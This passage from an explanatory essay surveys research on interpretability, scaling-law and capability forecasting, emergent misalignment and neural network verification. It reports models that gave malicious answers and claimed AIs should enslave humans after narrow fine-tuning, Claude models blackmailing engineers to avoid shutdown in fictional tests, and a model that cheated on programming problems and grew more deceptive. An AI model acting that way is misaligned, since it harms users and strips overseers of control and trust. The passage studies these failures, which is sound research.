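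Better tools and newer models account for some of this difference, but so does the way a job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts such later responses as extensions of one job. That is reasonable when someone has watched them develop during training. But people can find a link between almost any two things, so a link found afterwards is weak evidence that a neuron's responses belong to one job. Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds, and offers them only as a rough guide.

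Cammarata and other researchers at Goodfire followed the essay with stricter tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and then checked what someone could do with the descriptions:

- *Prediction.* A second model used them to tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy.
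- *Simulation.* The team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- *Synthesis.* Text written from a description made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since random text seldom looks like the text that a specialised neuron responds to. The third is much harder to pass with a wrong description. Such tests matter because interpretability methods can find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux,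 Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. Each neuron always adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a small change at one layer would alter the final output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average.

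Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

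Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither figure confirms the other. A neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects may still add only one concept to the output, as the "John" neuron does. Both results still suggest that neurons are much less mixed than most researchers had thought. The rest of a model may be more mixed. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the packing occurs instead in the running total to which every layer adds its results.

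### From labels to behaviour

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

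Both 90% and 0.01% could be fair estimates if they measure different things. In the three-neuron network described earlier, the first neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second detects whether both are. These labels are complete and correct, but we cannot work out what the network does from them alone, because that also depends on how the last neuron combines the two results. Someone who has labelled every neuron in a language model still has to find out how their outputs combine.

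Explaining a model's behaviour from its neurons would mean combining a great many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step while raising the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If this continues, larger models will need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but those neurons will be harder to follow because there will be more of them.

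A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that circuits traced directly through neurons are as compact as those traced through the substitutes that researchers train to replace neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons, chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activity also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results partly explain some behaviours, in the sense that they give an account people can use.

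### A few numbers that models cannot do without

Loosemore's concept-builder story suggests that a mind may contain a few mechanisms that look pointless but that everything else depends on. Language models contain something very similar. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports that a few of the numbers passing through a model can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. These numbers appear in the same few places in the network and stay almost the same whatever the text is about, so they seem to carry no information. But setting four of them to zero in a model with 7 billion weights cut its average score on standard tests from about 69% to 37%.

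Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one particular weight to zero, out of billions, left a model unable to produce sensible text, whereas removing 7,000 other unusually large weights did little harm. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81% as the next word. Without that weight, its first choice was "the", at 9%.

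An engineer tidying up such a model could easily have mistaken these numbers for errors and removed them, as Loosemore feared. But in a second experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the four activations with their average values instead of zero. The model then worked as well as before, which showed that it needs these numbers only as constants.

The best explanation of why it needs them involves attention. At each step, an attention head gives every earlier position i a score sᵢ and then calculates how much to draw from it:

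share of position i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all positions j)

The shares always add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no earlier word is relevant. If three words all have a score of 0, each gets a third of the attention, and the head adds an irrelevant mixture of them to the calculation. But if the first token in the text has a score of 5, it gets 98% of the attention and the three words get less than 1% each. The head then has almost no effect, as long as the first token contributes almost nothing when a head draws on it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the massive activations distinguish it from other tokens.

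If this account is right, models with another way to switch heads off should not develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained small models with extra constants built into their attention, and the massive activations did not appear. Zihan Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate that can reduce its output to nearly zero. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from about 47% to 5%, the massive activations largely disappeared, and the models performed slightly better.

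The super weights help to create massive activations. But when Yu and colleagues removed a super weight and restored only its huge activation, the model regained just 42% of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must affect something else too. They found that it also lowers the probabilities of very common words such as "the". Louis Owen and colleagues (2025) found that some models have massive activations that can be removed with little harm, and that the proposed remedies fail in some models.

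Loosemore was right that a system can depend on tiny parts that look useless, and nobody seems to have predicted these parts from the design of the transformer. But he also supposed that what such parts look like would have no relation to what they do for the system, and that a tidy design would never work without them. Here the relation turned out to be fairly simple. Researchers found it within a few years through the kind of experiment he recommended, and then built tidier models that worked without the parts. Tigges and colleagues also switched off weak activations and found that most of this activity made little difference, which counts against the idea that intelligence depends on a great deal of background mayhem. His prediction could still be true of something else, such as the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata does not understand. Someone could test this by switching off only those poles.

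### The objection from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) think that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks from their smallest parts upwards, is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that AI models are complex systems, and that people do not understand such systems by following their parts. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking molecules. They also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they point to a decade of promising methods that disappointed. Google DeepMind, for example, cut back its work on one kind of trained substitute in 2025 after a much simpler method proved better at detecting harmful requests.

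They recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, such as one that appears when a model writes something false, and learning to detect and change these patterns. This is a version of the view that the useful laws describe the whole system, though it still involves looking inside the model.

The strongest reason to doubt that mechanisms can explain a large network's behaviour is that its weights may have no short description. A trillion weights of two bytes each take up two terabytes, roughly two million times as much as the text of a long book, and most sets of weights that size cannot be described briefly. But training does not pick weights at random. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, and a page is enough to explain its method. Modular addition is much simpler than language or the world, though, so a complete explanation of a language model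 would presumably have to include most of what the model has learned.

But people seldom need a complete explanation. They want to know why a model gave an answer or whether it is hiding something, and a short account may be enough for that, as it was for the question about Dallas. AI agents can also write and test descriptions of far more neurons than people could study. This reduces the labour, but an account that only other machines can follow does not give people an explanation.

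The comparison with weather is limited because researchers routinely rerun a network after changing one small part, whereas nobody can restart a storm with one molecule moved. Knowing the mechanisms also lets researchers predict when a rule about the whole system will fail. For example, someone who knew only that language models attend strongly to the first token would have no reason to expect this to stop when engineers add a gate.

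Interpretability's track record has improved since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, but not enough to settle the matter. Most of the new results concern what single parts do, and the critics doubted that parts would explain the whole. Some researchers in the field had already lowered their aims. In May 2025, Nanda wrote that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, and defended it as one safeguard among several. That position is sensible, and it means giving up the hope that interpretability alone could show that a model is safe.

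### What counts as knowing the mechanism

Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, objecting to statements that nobody understands how language models work. They argue that people know the mechanism of artificial neural networks "because we designed and built them", and also know what the networks are for and what function they are trained to approximate. Each unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a well-understood statistical method, and Guest and her colleagues see no reason why many units should be more mysterious than one. They write that the data a network has stored in compressed form is what people do not understand.

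These critics are right that neural networks contain no unknown forces, and that loose talk of mysterious digital minds encourages people to imagine more than the evidence supports. The researchers they criticise agree with them about the arithmetic. In a 2023 announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic wrote that "we understand the math of the trained network exactly", but said it did not understand why this mathematics produces the network's behaviour. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise notes that mathematics and code specify networks completely, and attributes the difficulty of predicting them to how hard they are to understand.

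The two sides use "mechanism" for different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system: the task it performs, the method it uses, and the physical or numerical steps that carry out the method. Guest and colleagues mean the steps, which are the low-level mechanisms. Interpretability researchers mostly mean the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by many researchers in the field, gives its aim as understanding the "computational mechanisms" that underlie what networks can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the word the same way when he writes that people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding models' internal mechanisms.

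Someone can know a network's task and the calculations it performs without knowing its method. Before anyone decoded the network that adds modulo 113, its makers knew its task and its training data, which was just a list of correct sums. They had also chosen every rule its neurons follow and could read every weight. But they did not know that it used trigonometry, and similar networks turned out to use a different method.

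Understanding one unit is not enough either, because a group can do things that no single unit can. Suppose a unit outputs yes only when w₁x + w₂y + b is positive, as a logistic regression would, and we want it to output yes when exactly one of x and y is 1. When both are 0 it must output no, so b must be zero or negative. When only one is 1 it must output yes, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding these two shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2b is positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is zero or positive. The unit therefore wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1, whatever the weights, but three units together can get every case right.

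Guest and colleagues could reply that anyone who understands the three neurons and their connections also understands the network. That is true of three neurons, because a person can hold all the steps in mind, but a large language model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, which is too many to follow this way. Whether knowing all those neurons and connections counts as knowing the mechanism depends largely on how "mechanism" is defined. People who want to know why a model gave a particular answer still need an account of its method, and for most answers nobody has one.

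## Can behaviour be forecast without knowing the mechanisms?

Some behaviour can be forecast without knowing the mechanisms. Before training a large language model, developers forecast how well it will predict text, and outside testers have charted the growth of AI's abilities for years, both without inspecting the models' weights. These methods have a much poorer record of predicting what a model will do in kinds of situations that nobody has tried.

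### Scaling laws

Developers can usually afford a very large training run only once, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes, so they forecast its loss from smaller runs. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

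Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text or the amount of computing. For computing, C, the law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Researchers fit two numbers, the constant C₀ and the exponent, to the results of finished runs. The law is a straight line on a graph of log L against log C, and researchers extend that line to make a forecast. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If one run ends with a loss of 3.0 and another with ten times the computing ends at 2.67, a developer would forecast 2.38 for a run with a hundred times the computing of the first. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. The exponents for weights and text are somewhat larger, about 0.076 and 0.095, according to the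 survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range. These trends are a good example of the laws the third camp hopes for, with a handful of variables in place of billions of weights. They also meet Krakauer and colleagues' minimum test for emergence.

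The law can't hold forever in this form, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and no one can predict every next word of a text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and researchers fit it along with A, B, α and β. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can look for the N and D that give the lowest loss.

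Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training very large models on relatively little text, and developers followed that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues' later analysis of hundreds of runs indicated that weights and text should grow roughly in proportion, so a model trained with a hundred times the computing should have ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. Many existing models were therefore too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. The first law had fitted its data very well, but the advice developers drew from it was wrong and expensive to follow. The constants also vary between network designs, and the formulas may fail for small models trained for unusually long.

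Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know. A developer would know how well the next model will predict text on average, but not whether it can write a legal brief.

### The length of tasks that AI completes

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to usefulness. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

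chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and the researchers fit the horizon h and the steepness b to each model's results. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours fails at 20% of two-hour tasks, even though they are well within its horizon.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

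This trend can be found without examining a model's internals, and it has been useful for forecasting. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used it to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already felt "much too conservative", because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that the original forecast was closer than Cotra feared, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

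The trend has also sped up, from growth of about three times a year to about ten, a doubling time of 3.6 months. A post on LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing. METR's November figures show no sign of that yet. The forecast may be wrong, but it sensibly relies on what is producing the trend, which the trend line alone doesn't show.

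Two reanalyses found the growth rate more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

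A larger doubt is whether forecasts hold for work that nobody can check automatically. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily reward right answers in training. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its general capabilities index. An accurate forecast of aggregate skill can therefore still mislead an employer about a particular job.

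### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not grow as smoothly as the loss falls, so nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from small models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On some tasks that required several steps of reasoning, for example, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

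In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump might come from the way researchers keep score, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, whatever happened on the others, its scores are

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the first model to the last, while the score rises more than eightfold. A still weaker model, with an accuracy of 0.5 per token, would score 0.001 and almost certainly get every question wrong on a test of a hundred. A plot of accuracy per token would show steady improvement, and anyone who knew how long the answers were could have forecast the jump in score.

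This is a strong objection to inferring a sudden change inside the model from a sudden jump in its score, but the jump can still be important. Someone who asks for a ten-digit bank account number has no use for one with nine correct digits, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

Du and colleagues answered that some jumps remain even when the measure changes. In a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they write that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They propose to define an emergent ability by the loss a model has reached instead of its size. This should help forecasters, because scaling laws predict the loss. But forecasters learn the tipping point for a given task only when some model passes it, so they may still fail to predict when an ability will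 first appear.

The dispute has since narrowed. Whether a jump is real or an illusion depends on the task and on what counts as success. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it improving steadily, which is largely a question of how to define "emergent". The more serious limit for forecasting is that Schaeffer and colleagues' method applies only to tasks somebody has already chosen to measure, so it cannot help with behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

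### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of such behaviour in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

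*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that control training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered that the assistant gave it to a user who had not asked for it.

Experts had not foreseen the result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

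Later teams found the effect in many settings, at very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for models trained on bad medical advice, 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. *Position* (2026) cites 4.01% for models trained on misaligned code. It also reports 5.88% after training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences, so the training examples need not be malicious.

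Some of this variation comes from how answers are scored. Another language model usually reads each answer and scores it out of 100 for coherence and alignment. In the *Position* experiments, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Different judges, thresholds and questions give different rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. So even after the discovery, a forecast of the overall rate would be little help in predicting what a given model will do.

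### A mechanism found afterwards

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on wrong advice in any of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, had a stronger effect than training on code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

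The team then used a trained substitute of the kind described earlier to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They added each of these features artificially to the original model, to see which ones made it misbehave, and subtracted them from the misaligned models, to see which ones restored good behaviour.
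3. They read the texts that activated the ten most powerful features.

The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the misaligned versions.

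This suggests that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character as it learned to predict human writing, and that training on bad advice strengthens a villainous character because doing so makes bad advice more likely. The model would then also express that character's other views, such as who should rule the world. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Boosting a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

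Knowing the mechanism also improved the forecasts. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Behavioural tests detected misalignment only when at least a quarter of the health-advice examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were bad. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored zero on the tests. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it was more deceptive than before.

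Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the explanation. They describe emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which training affects a model's answer to a question more when the question is closer to the training examples. To test this, they recorded the activity that each prompt produced in a middle layer of six open models before any harmful training. They measured how far the activity for each of 822 test prompts was from the average for the training prompts, then trained the models and scored their answers. Closer prompts drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship between the two rankings. The pattern did not appear when the researchers only instructed a model to play an evil character.

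They also found that rewriting advice examples as code, or code examples as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Training on medical or financial advice produced very similar internal changes in one model, but the changes from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Subtracting the insecure-code change from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

The forecast is impressive but less specific than it sounds. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in whichever layer gave the best results, so single answers are presumably harder to predict. More importantly, the distances rank the prompts from most to least affected, but they don't show that bad medical advice will make a model evil in the first place, which someone had to observe. The persona account at least gives a reason for it, and may be compatible with the distance results,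 since Wang and colleagues also found that training on code left a different internal pattern from training on advice.

Some researchers doubt that the phenomenon is stable enough to need a deep explanation. Wang and colleagues had realigned a misaligned model with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but traces it largely to a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. They found only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature. Such sensitivity to small details of the data makes it harder to forecast a model's behaviour from a general description of its training.

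### When alignment training carries over

Developers rely on the opposite effect, in which good behaviour spreads from a limited set of examples to situations the examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied when this happens in Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's earlier alignment training consisted almost entirely of conversations. It worked well for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not carry over reliably when the models acted as agents. In tests with fictional scenarios, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

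Training a model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as many of these lowered it to about 1%.

The team got the same result with a set of conversations 28 times smaller, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The model trained on this set also did better in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the audit results. After such training, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

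The simplest way to forecast a model's behaviour is to test it and assume that it will go on behaving the same way. This method is less reliable when developers have trained the model on cases that resemble the test, because the score still accurately measures behaviour in the test but is no longer a guide to behaviour in other situations.

The effect of alignment training can also depend on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Early training doesn't always prevail, though. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different early training all became misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning, including those that had behaved best beforehand.

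Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize better than others. Lindsey's team now wants to use interpretability to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Judging models by their written reasoning is also becoming harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps.

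### Averages and particular conduct

Forecasts made without knowing the mechanisms work best for averages over many cases of a familiar kind, such as a model's loss on ordinary text or the share of software tasks it completes, because the peculiarities of single cases largely cancel out. Averages are therefore a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model turns deceptive in one context out of every 10,000, and its loss in that context changes by a whole unit, its average loss changes by 0.0001, which is far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

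Forecasts of specific behaviour in new conditions are much less accurate. Researchers did not expect that training a model on insecure code would make it express a desire to rule over people, and Anthropic's conversational training did not prepare its models to work as agents. Behaviour is easier to forecast when conditions stay the same. Once researchers have measured how often a model blackmails people in a certain test, they can expect a similar rate in another hundred runs of that test.

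Partial knowledge of a model's insides can improve a forecast long before anyone understands the whole model. Li, Dai and colleagues used distances between patterns of activity to predict which questions would draw evil answers, without knowing what the patterns meant. Wang and colleagues got an early warning from one feature out of 2.1 million. Amodei's claim that meaningful prediction requires understanding the mechanisms is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

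In both cases, however, the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for. Wang and colleagues also tried the first step of their search without questions designed to reveal that misconduct. The toxic persona feature and the main sarcastic features were still among the 100 that had changed most, but the team did not show that they could have identified these features as dangerous without knowing about the misconduct.

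## What can be verified about an AI system?

Engineers can prove that some neural networks, including one with 138 million weights, have a stated property in every case within a stated range. This is called verification, and it differs from testing, which checks only a sample of cases. Such proofs show that complexity does not rule out all guarantees. But the properties proved are narrow, and nobody knows how to state the property people most want from an AI, that it will do no harm, in a provable form.

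### Bounding a network's output

Verification starts with a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output is at most 1.5". A program then calculates bounds on the output that hold across the whole range. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the program splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

The two-neuron network described earlier, which subtracts its inputs in both orders, is a convenient example. It computes

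ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. Then a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so the network's output is at most 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. It allows for both neurons to output 1 at once, which cannot happen because a − b and b − a are never both positive. Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem:

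- If a is at least b, the second neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a is less than b, the first neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the output never exceeds 1. It reaches 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, so 1 is the maximum. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

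The drawback of splitting is that each added neuron can double the number of cases, because a neuron's input can be positive or negative. A network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the height of the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using this line for both neurons gives

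output ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, so we get the true maximum without splitting. Normally, though, the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best verification programs combine bounds of this kind with splitting. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes that such bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

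### Which networks current tools can handle

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, 1 − ReLU(z − x − y) is 1 when the condition "x or y or not z" holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can check many such conditions at once, and extra neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A method that always determined quickly whether some input satisfies every condition would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

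Most networks are not worst cases. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved them all. Katz and colleagues also found that they could ignore many neurons during the search. They tested their method on 45 small networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network never advises an aircraft to stay on course when another is close enough and on a collision course with it.

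The original checks on these networks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 standard checks with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved the property in 139 cases and in the other 47 found an input that violated it, which shows engineers where the network goes wrong.

The competition covered networks of very different sizes. Some of the winning program's results were:

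| Network | Weights | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is right across a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small image transformers | about 70,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| Medium-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 177 of 200 |
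| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

Size is not the only obstacle. The winning program had more difficulty with the transformers, whose design is closest to that of language models, than with a network about 2,000 times larger, partly because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy cases. Another program reported proofs for all 200 cases, but that result is hard to assess because the designers had also removed most of the cases with known violations. The benchmark would therefore rarely expose a false claim of proof, and this program gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

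The VGG16 results nevertheless contradict Worden's (2026) claim in *AI and World Models* that there is "no deductive way to prove any general property" of a large neural network across a set of inputs. His reason is that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output, but the winning program proved for 18 sets of inputs that the permitted changes to a picture could not change VGG16's label. Worden may still be right about much broader properties, such as one covering every possible input to a language model.

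Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. They trained one network in the competition to classify small pictures correctly even when each colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. It classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, and a program could prove for 66.0% of all pictures that the answer was correct and that no change within that limit would alter it. When developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

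Verification programs can have bugs. In one competition, the program that finished fourth gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Many of the programs also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network when it runs. The competition's organisers eventually want programs to produce proofs that other software can check.

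### "Harmless" has no formal definition

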